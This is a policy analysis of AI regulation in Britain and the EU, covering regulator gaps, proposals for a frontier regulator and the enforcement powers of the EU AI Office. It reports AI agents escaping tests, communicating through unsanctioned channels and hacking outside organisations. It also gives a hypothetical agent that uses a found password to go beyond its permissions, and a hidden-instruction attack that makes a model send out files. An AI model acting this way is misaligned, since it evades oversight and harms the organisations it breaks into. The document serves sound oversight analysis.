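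One objection is that the regulators' fields don't cover everything AI can do. In the nudification case, Ofcom had to rely on a rule about age checks until Parliament created a new offence. Parliament can keep filling such gaps, but each one needs its own legislation, and people may be harmed in the meantime. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, complained in March 2026 about this "Bill by Bill approach" and asked for a single AI bill covering every sector, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026). The government itself acknowledged in the white paper that businesses found the existing patchwork of laws uncertain and inconsistent.

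The regulators also differ in skills and money. In February 2024 the government offered £10 million to improve AI expertise across all of them, a tenth of what it had initially given AISI's predecessor. Ofcom and the CMA can hire data scientists, but a small body such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which deals with discrimination in hiring, would struggle to examine a recruitment model.

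The most serious objection is that no regulator is responsible for the model itself. Each regulator supervises particular uses, and a general-purpose model has thousands of them. Defenders of the design can reply that this doesn't matter as long as some regulator is responsible for each harmful use. Donelan's own example, a chatbot giving medical advice, is a good test of that reply.

### Who can act on harmful medical advice?

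Suppose a man taking the blood thinner warfarin asks a general chatbot which painkiller to buy for a sore back. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding in people on warfarin, and he ends up in hospital. Even chatbots built for health questions make medical mistakes. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which ChatGPT Health coped with "textbook emergencies" but often advised waiting in subtler cases, where clinicians would have recommended urgent care.

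The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is the obvious regulator for a chatbot that answers questions about drugs, since it knows the most about them. But it would have to show that the company intended the chatbot for a medical purpose. It would judge this from the instructions, labelling and advertising. A company that sells a general assistant for writing, coding and everyday questions can say that it didn't intend this, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their health. In that case, the chatbot is probably not a medical device, and the MHRA can do very little.

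If another firm built a symptom checker on the same model and sold it to clinics, the MHRA could suspend the symptom checker. The British design works well here because the product has a clear medical purpose and an expert regulator, but the general chatbot would stay on sale with the same flaw. The clearer definition that the commission recommended might bring some chatbots under the MHRA, depending on what the government decides to include.

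Ofcom could act only in unusual versions of the case. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, but the Act's duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, and bad advice to an adult about ibuprofen is normally neither. Ofcom would have much stronger grounds to act if the user were a child and the chatbot encouraged her to take a harmful quantity of a drug, because the Act lists such content as harmful to children. The new power over AI services wouldn't help the man either, since giving mistaken medical advice is not in itself a priority offence.

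A man harmed by medical advice he got from a chatbot could sue the company behind it, but not the chatbot itself, because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, as Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* explains. He would have to prove negligence or rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It is doubtful whether that Act covers software supplied over the internet. The General Medical Council could investigate a doctor who passed on the chatbot's advice, but this man asked the chatbot himself.

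The remaining regulator, the CMA, could treat the company's advertising as misleading if it promoted the chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice and the company knew that the chatbot often got drug interactions wrong. The CMA would need evidence of harm to consumers in general, so one man's injury would probably not be enough. A company that made no medical claims and warned users to check the chatbot's answers with a doctor would be much harder to pursue. Even if the CMA won, the company could comply by withdrawing the advertisement without changing the model.

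## The case for and against a British frontier AI regulator

None of the regulators in the warfarin example could order the company to fix its model. A frontier AI regulator could, because its authority would cover the companies that develop the most capable models, however their customers use them. Britain doesn't have one. Keir Starmer's government promised binding rules for these companies but never brought them in. In November 2026 a committee of MPs made the case again, while ministers were already adding a narrower set of powers over AI developers to a bill on cybersecurity.

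### The bill that Starmer's government planned

The Commons science committee reported on the governance of AI in May 2024, shortly before the general election, so the new Labour government wrote the reply. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers agreed that Britain needed legislation specific to AI. They promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and to put AISI on a statutory footing.

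The second promise was weaker than it sounds because, according to SCL, the aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Even with its own statute, AISI could still have had to ask developers for access to each model it tested.

The Tony Blair Institute paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a government drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI while also trying to use AI for economic growth. The plan for a bill lapsed, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one.

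In October, three months after Burnham's arrival, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government that was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had written to the AI minister in September to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article in *The Times*. He was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which did not commit the government to any of them.

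### Ten gaps and a new regulator

Byrne's committee opened an inquiry on 13 October. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) describes the first session, in which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained that they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, and AISI and senior officials appeared last.

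The resulting report, *Guardrails for growth*, came out on 18 November. In it the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable, or how much risk is too much.
2. No public body has a statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on what developers do before release, when they train a model, use it internally and try to keep it contained.
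5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Developers don't have to report incidents.
7. No public body has adequate power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a model's weights.
9. The law on liability and redress does too little for people whom AI harms.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

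The committee proposes a regulator separate from AISI. To close the second to seventh gaps, it would need powers to demand access, evidence and incident reports, to have safety claims checked, and to hold back a model. The European Commission has roughly these powers over general-purpose models.

A regulator could not close every gap. Compensation is mostly a matter for the courts, and whistleblower protection falls largely under employment law. The first gap is for ministers to close. The committee insists that a government accountable to Parliament decide which risks society should accept.

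The regulator would depend on decisions about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a test shows that a new model can break into a simulated company network on its own. An official couldn't decide from that result alone whether to block the model, because the same skill helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Someone has to decide how much help to attackers is too much. If the regulator set that limit itself, with no guidance from Parliament, it would probably have to defend the limit in court the first time it stopped a release.

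The committee also doubts that any one measure is enough. Alongside targeted rules, it suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The duty would be the biggest change for developers. British workplace law has had a similar duty since 1974, when Parliament required employers to protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable and left inspectors and courts to apply this to each new machine. Such a duty would not go out of date when models change, but companies would know less precisely what the law requires, at least until courts had decided the first few cases.

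Other parliamentarians want legislation for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. It found in September that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and argued that the duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever is best able to prevent it. A frontier regulator would address only some of these concerns, because many of the systems the committee worries about, such as those that profile prisoners or flag workers for discipline, need not use a frontier model.

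The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, has called the government's approach "chronically insufficient" and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", according to a speaker in a parliamentary debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*.

### The AI clause in the cybersecurity bill

Britain may get some binding powers over AI developers before it decides whether to create an AI regulator. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, water and health care, to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents.

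The Bill extends these rules to more kinds of company. The law firm Travers Smith's briefing, *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, explains that data centres above certain thresholds will count as essential services, and that the new rules apply to companies that provide the relevant services in Britain even if they are based elsewhere. Regulators will also be able to designate certain suppliers as critical, which brings them under the rules because an essential service depends on them.

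On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that the government would explore changes to the Bill, which was not originally about AI, to cover AI risks to hospitals and utilities. These risks included "loss of control", in which an autonomous system evades human oversight. The government also wanted a way to identify and report near misses. Ministers tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again.

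Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, both the model and its developer could come under the Bill as critical suppliers.

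Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs. The agent lacks the permissions to finish a job, so it finds a password in an old file and uses it to enter the system that controls the substations. An engineer notices and shuts the agent down before anyone loses power. Because no customers were affected, the company may have no incident to report. If regulations under the new clause covered near misses, the company would have to report this one, and officials could then ask the agent's developer whether its other customers faced the same risk.

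Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow the Bill. Ministers will probably use them to decide which duties apply to which developers and which events count as incidents. The size of the fines for AI developers may also be set then. For the more serious breaches of its general rules, the Bill as introduced allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 4% rate is slightly above the EU's 3% for model providers.

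Smith objects that ministers added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving both houses perhaps a single day to examine it. This is a fair complaint about a power that could reach companies worldwide. The promised consultation gives companies another chance to comment, but MPs and peers will have little say over the regulations that follow.

The Bill was not yet law at the end of November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the Bill as going through Parliament.

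Even on Smith's broad reading, the clause would not create a frontier regulator, because it would cover AI developers only as suppliers to essential services. A developer whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to the public would come under it only if a hospital or another essential service also relied on the model. Smith's list of powers also doesn't include approving a model before release.

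### Can Britain compel access from foreign developers?

Supporters of a regulator point out that voluntary access can end, as it did in September 2026, when AISI lost early access to new American models for several weeks. Under a statutory duty, a company could no longer stop cooperating just because it had changed its mind.

The obvious objection to a British regulator is that the leading developers are foreign. Smith points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own. This is true of ownership but less true of location. Google DeepMind has an American parent company, but its headquarters are in London, and its offices and many of its researchers are within easy reach of a British court.

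Parliament can impose the duty on the others as a condition of doing business in Britain, as the cybersecurity bill does. OpenAI and Anthropic have paying customers in Britain, and a regulator could fine them or restrict their sales. But Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world economy, so a company might prefer to launch late there.

The threat to shut a leading developer out of the market is weaker still because British businesses and public services rely on American and Chinese models. Carrying it out would hurt the people the regulator was trying to protect, and the developer would know this. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, makes a related point about AISI, which helps Britain keep in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but has to be careful as calls for regulation grow.

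A duty would therefore work best in ordinary disputes. If a company was in a hurry or worried about an embarrassing result, a legal deadline and a moderate fine would probably be enough to make it hand over the model. They would be of little use if the company's own government had ordered it not to.

### Would a regulator cost AISI its cooperation?

At present, a developer serving British users decides which risks to test for, runs most of the tests and judges whether the results are good enough. It has strong commercial reasons to judge generously. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, the minister, Narayan (2026), told the Commons that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology.

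Outside checks at release are not enough, because AI agents can do harm while their developer is still testing them. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped from one of the company's own tests. According to the House of Commons letter about the incident, they communicated through an unsanctioned message board before hacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Companies' internal use of AI is also becoming more important. In a November letter to the prime minister, AISI warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development (quoted in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute considers it "highly uncertain" how far this will go. If a company's most capable system spends months before its release working on a successor, someone outside the company needs to know what it is doing in that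 time.

However, companies currently tell AISI things they would hesitate to tell a regulator. Partly for this reason, the Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to be independent and to stay out of regulation. The committee proposes addressing this concern by creating a separate regulator to issue orders, so that AISI can continue testing with companies' consent.

The new regulator would be hard to keep separate from AISI. It would need people who understand frontier models, and it would have to compete with AISI for them. If it relied on AISI's findings instead, anything an engineer told AISI could be used as evidence.

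Parliament could reduce the problem by restricting what AISI may pass on, for example by letting it keep a company's disclosures confidential unless it found an immediate danger to life. The regulator would then have to use its own powers to get evidence directly from the companies, and have someone else check it.

The Cabinet Office wants Britain to take a leading role in "AI verification", which means checking claims about how a company developed and tested a system. Private auditors might do this work. But private checks can be unreliable, as they were in finance before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to assess the banks' own products and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. A regulator would have to approve the auditors, and preferably choose which one examined each company.

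On balance, the loss of cooperation seems to justify designing the regulator carefully but not doing without one. Companies would still have commercial reasons to work with AISI.

### Stopping a release, and what delay costs

In October, according to the Cabinet Office, the minister told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He could only ask, because no British body has a general power to block the release of a dangerous model.

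*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that some peers called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, including a "kill switch". This would be quite different from a power to stop a release. An official deciding on a release might have weeks and a full set of test results, but in an emergency might have only an hour and a few confused reports. The model might also be running on servers in Virginia.

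A shutdown would also affect everyone who was using the model for something harmless. If a hospital had built its appointment system on the model, appointments would stop. British companies also rely too heavily on foreign technology, according to the headline of Kelly's article. A government that has no substitute ready will be slow to order a shutdown.

Critics of letting a regulator stop releases worry most about delay. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which compared model releases in Britain and the EU with those in the United States. It found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

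These figures support the objection less than they seem to. Britain has no frontier regulator, so one can't have caused its 7%. The difference between Britain and the EU is four percentage points, and the AI Act can explain at most part of it if companies were also considering the EU's data protection and competition rules. The percentages also count a model that arrived a week late the same as one that never arrived. The figures do support the narrower claim that companies already treat the British market differently from the American one, and could do so more often if launching in Britain became harder.

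Which models are delayed may matter more than the number of delays. A regulator would concentrate on the most capable models, which British security teams want most. Smith gives the example of people who used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If Britain held such a model back while it was on sale elsewhere, attackers abroad could use it against British websites whose defenders had no access to it.

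This is a serious problem for any country that tries to stop a release alone. It applies mainly to cyberattacks, which cross borders easily. It applies much less to a model that is dangerous because of what it does inside its British users' systems, such as an agent that ignores its limits at an electricity company. A regulator could also give hospitals, banks and security teams early access while keeping a model from the general public. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in September, when it restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations.

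### Burnham's plan to start with an international agreement

The government has not rejected legislation. In the same October announcement, the Cabinet Office quotes the minister's promise to "legislate wherever necessary". The government is also preparing for incidents that the law doesn't prevent. Narayan's statement promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

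But Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British bill, Business Quarter reported in December. On 30 November he told MPs, in the exchange that Byrne published, that the day should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his proposal for a Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. Governments would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would also cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

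There is a good argument for this sequence. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, both countries belong to the G20, and their governments can impose requirements on these companies that Britain can't. If all the main markets had the same tests, a developer would also gain nothing by launching late in one of them.

The argument against it is mostly that it would be slow. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. Even after a successful compact, each country would still have to pass its own legislation, and Britain would then need to give a public body the power to demand the disclosures and carry out the checks. Britain could prepare that legislation now. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to pursue the compact and the legislation together. Alongside its domestic proposals, it has asked for evidence on how Britain could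 use the G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

### An open-weight model from abroad

Suppose Britain has a frontier AI regulator with all the powers it could want, and a Chinese company is about to publish the weights of a model that is very good at hacking.

A British regulator might demand test results from an AI company that has no office, staff or paying customers in Britain. If the company didn't answer, the regulator could fine it but would have no practical way to collect the fine.

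If a company publishes a model's weights and thousands of people download them on the first day, the regulator could order British websites and data centres to stop hosting the file. This would inconvenience some users, but anyone could still get it from a server abroad.

A British software firm then builds an agent on the model and sells it to a water company. The regulator has real power here because both companies are in Britain. It can require the software firm to test the agent and add safeguards, and it can tell the water company to disconnect it. The cybersecurity bill might allow much of this without a new regulator. If Smith's reading is right, the Chinese developer could count as a critical supplier too, but fining it would be no easier.

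Meanwhile, a criminal group in another country uses the same weights to attack the water company. No rule for developers or users in Britain will stop it. The water company's protection depends on whether it has already fixed the flaws the model can find.

A regulator could still have helped in the months before open-weight models caught up with closed ones. If officials had guaranteed access to closed models and developers had to report incidents, officials could have told water companies what to fix and ordered slow ones to act faster. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre can already give such warnings, as long as developers keep cooperating.

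The regulator could also do more about open-weight models that come from London. A British law could require Google DeepMind to show that a new version of its open-weight Gemma models was safe before publishing it. Only the Chinese government could impose the same requirement on the Chinese company.

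## The European AI Office and its powers over model providers

The European Commission already holds most of the powers that British MPs want for a frontier regulator, and the AI Office does the work on its behalf.

The Office is a department of the European Commission, not a separate agency. Article 88 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust enforcement to the Office. The Office's staff read the documents and arrange the tests, but a fine is legally a decision of the Commission, whose members are nominated by national governments.

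Two other bodies, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel, have advisory roles. The board has one representative from each member state. The panel has 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If the panel believes a model poses a systemic risk, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which is one of the grounds for testing the model.

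### Which models, and what their providers must do

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models get some relief from these duties.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including through adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking. A start-up that trains a small model for drafting letters has only the basic duties.

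As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so the Office should hear about it before the public does. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

The rules apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. The law firm WSGR notes that providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The extra time probably matters little to the leading companies, which replace their best models every few months.

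### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Article 55 requires a provider to assess systemic risks but does not specify how many tests to run or what to write down. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models supplies this detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Microsoft has signed the code and that X has signed only the safety and security chapter.

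If a company has signed the code, the Office can check whether the company follows it. A company that hasn't signed must explain its own method of complying and persuade the Office that the method is good enough. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive "increased trust" and other companies will have to provide more detailed information.

The difference between companies that signed the code and those that didn't is clearest in incident reporting. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code's safety chapter gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. If a signatory took three weeks, the Office could point to a deadline that the company had accepted. Meta hasn't signed, so the Office would have to argue that the same delay was "undue". Even so, to fine a signatory,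 the Commission has to show that the company broke the Act, not just the code.

### From a conversation to a decision

Article 89 gives companies that build on a model the right to file a complaint, which can begin a case. For example, a German firm that has built a legal research tool on a large American model might discover that a hidden instruction in a document can make the model send files to an outside address. It could then complain that the provider's documentation doesn't mention this.

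The Office would normally start with a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff discuss the problem with the provider. The European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". The Office held them throughout the year before it had enforcement powers, and it expects to hold more now.

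If the provider's answers are vague, the Office can send a formal request for information under Article 91, and a vague answer to that request could lead to a fine.

If a provider's documents describe a filter against hidden instructions but don't show whether it works, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" about the provider's own tests and safeguards. To get access, the European Commission adopts a decision that lists what the provider must open up and by when. This can include the weights and source code if the evaluation needs them. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 also lets it set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. Without this, a reluctant provider could offer access so slow that the tests would take months.

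Outside experts can run the tests. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with the provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any model provider in at least the past 12 months. This precaution is sensible but could be hard to follow strictly, since Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin and AI companies are their obvious customers. The regulation doesn't forbid such contracts, so the Commission can still appoint a good expert who has worked for a developer. The provider can object if it doubts the expert's independence.

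If the tests show that the filter fails, the Commission can order the provider to fix it under Article 93, or accept the provider's promise to fix it and make that promise binding. If criminals were already using the flaw to steal patients' records, the Commission could keep the model off the market as an interim measure without waiting for the tests.

Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must open proceedings and send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting evidence, and can ask for an extension by giving reasons before the deadline. It can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts may normally read the documents in full, while its own employees get versions without other companies' secrets. The Commission then either imposes a fine or closes the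 case.

The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total, so a provider gains little by answering slowly.

### How large a fine can be

The cap of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, works out very differently for a small provider and a large one:

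| Provider's turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

The small provider faces a much higher maximum fine relative to its size. It is unlikely to pay anything close to 37.5% of its turnover, though, because the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

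The same maximum fine applies whether a provider breaches its duties, misleads the Office, refuses access or ignores an order. Christoph gives a lower figure of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets no lower maximum. A lower maximum would have given a provider with a dangerous model a reason to refuse access and pay the smaller fine.

### The Digital Omnibus and AI applications

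The AI Act classes an application such as ChatGPT as an AI system, which is legally separate from the model behind it. Until July 2026, the Office could monitor such a system if the same company had made the model, but the Act did not make it the only authority in charge. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, changed this. It entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

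The Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. So the Office supervises both ChatGPT and OpenAI's models. If a Spanish start-up builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the Office supervises the model and a Spanish authority supervises the tool. The Office also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

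There are exceptions to the rule for companies that make both the model and the system. National authorities keep responsibility for:

- systems related to products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- systems that police forces, border authorities or, for their financial services, financial institutions provide
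- systems for the administration of justice

The Omnibus also gave the Office stronger powers to investigate these systems. It can inspect a company's premises, with a judge's permission where national law requires it, and order the company to preserve data. It can also recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules. The 2024 text of Articles 91 to 93 contains no right to enter premises, so the Office may find it easier to enter a developer's premises when investigating its chatbot than when investigating its model.

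But the Office can enforce only the duties the Act imposes. In the EU, it would oversee the general chatbot that recommended ibuprofen to a man on warfarin if the same company had made both the chatbot and the model. The company's main duty for such a chatbot today is to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, which would not have helped him. If the company had sold the chatbot for medical use, it would probably be a medical device, and a national authority would oversee it instead.

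### What the Office has done since August

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. Some questions covered safety and security, others copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers.

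The Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on models, and tips from whistleblowers. It needed these sources of information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The Commission issued warnings in September but, as far as is publicly known, took no new formal step. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. The date matters because, according to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it in public. On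 11 September Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model.

By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission has not described the testing as an evaluation under Article 92.

The next known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. They were a response to the hack of Hugging Face and a similar incident at Anthropic, whose model had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their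 safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By 6 December the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order or a fine for any provider.

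### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

It is unclear whether the Office has authority over these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the testing of models outside the Office's authority. The exemption is meant to let companies experiment without treating every prototype as a product. If it covers everything that happens before release, the Office has no authority over an unreleased AI agent that breaks out of a laboratory and attacks a hospital.

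The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. According to Stanciuc, the people who spoke to Bloomberg think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company broke the law by failing to foresee and prevent the escape, even though running the test was legal.

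Whether a model was already on the market when the company tested it could also settle much of the dispute. If it was, the exemption for work before release would be hard to invoke. If it was an unreleased prototype, the lawyers' objection is much stronger, and the EU's Court of Justice would probably have to decide. The result will also affect other models that companies use internally before release.

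### Is the Office large enough?

A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office has 145 staff in six teams. The AI safety team has 38 and the regulation and compliance team 34. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives Virkkunen's slightly higher figure of over 40 people in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Even on that figure, the Office has little more than one person in the safety unit for each provider that received a request in August. The Omnibus has since added the providers' own applications to the Office's workload.

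Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the 2027 EU budget. If all 38 went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people, 50 short of the recommended minimum. The Omnibus added a sentence to the Act promising the Office "adequate resources", but the normal budget procedure determines the amount.

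Money is only part of the Office's difficulty in hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written soon after the rules for models took effect in August 2025, reports that at least two people had left the Office that year for Britain's AISI. AISI had started with more than twice the Office's €46.5 million budget and more freedom from civil service procedures.

A small staff can still supervise a few companies closely. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the developers of the most capable models. The Office seems to have done the opposite in August, since most of that month's requests went to companies outside the existing dialogues. That choice is easier to defend if the leading developers were already answering questions, but the October requests suggest their answers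 were not good enough.

### Dialogue and independence

The Office has good reason to start with informal talks, because companies are often franker in them, as they are with AISI. Unlike AISI, the Office can compel a company that stops cooperating. It did so in October, within about ten weeks of getting its powers.

But dialogue depends on what companies choose to disclose. In November several organisations, including Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. In the letter, which Uuk summarises, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including companies' reported test results. This criticism is hard to answer. The Office can already demand access to a model's weights, but it needs staff who know how to use them. Until it carries out an evaluation, neither the companies nor the public can know whether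 it has enough such staff.

The Digital Services Act gives some idea of how quickly a case might move. Its main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. Opening a case against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter would be about as fast. But the Commission did not fine X until December 2025, and a fine two years into a case would punish an AI company for a model it had long since replaced. Orders and interim measures could therefore matter more than fines, and a preference for dialogue is riskiest if it delays those orders and measures.

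The Office's independence is also open to question. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent of governments, but the AI Office answers to commissioners who also conduct trade talks with the United States and want American support for a global agreement on AI. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Officials preparing a case against a company such as OpenAI would know that their decision could affect tariffs on European cars.

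There are also arguments for leaving enforcement with the Commission. It announced the Google fine, so it is willing to act against large American companies. A new agency would need legislation and would have to recruit from the same small pool of engineers. Christoph also points out that central enforcement avoids a problem with data protection law, where some national authorities lack staff and apply the rules inconsistently.

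Political pressure on the Commission would be hardest to detect if it led the Commission to do nothing. A company can ask the Court of Justice to cancel a fine, and the court will examine the Commission's reasons, but it is much harder for anyone to make the Commission open a case. The Commission could decide not to open proceedings after a complaint from the German firm with the leaking research tool. If it did open them, the firm would have a right to comment before the Commission closed them.

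## National authorities under the EU AI Act

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most applications that the models' developers build on them. National authorities are responsible for nearly every other AI system in the EU, from exam-marking software to surgical robots. Each of the 27 member states chooses its own authorities.

### Market surveillance, notifying authorities and notified bodies

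Every member state needs at least one market surveillance authority to check AI systems that are already on sale. The EU has long used such authorities to take unsafe toys and electrical goods off the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can:

- demand a provider's documents, data sets and source code
- monitor systems remotely
- order corrections
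- impose penalties

Any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to them.

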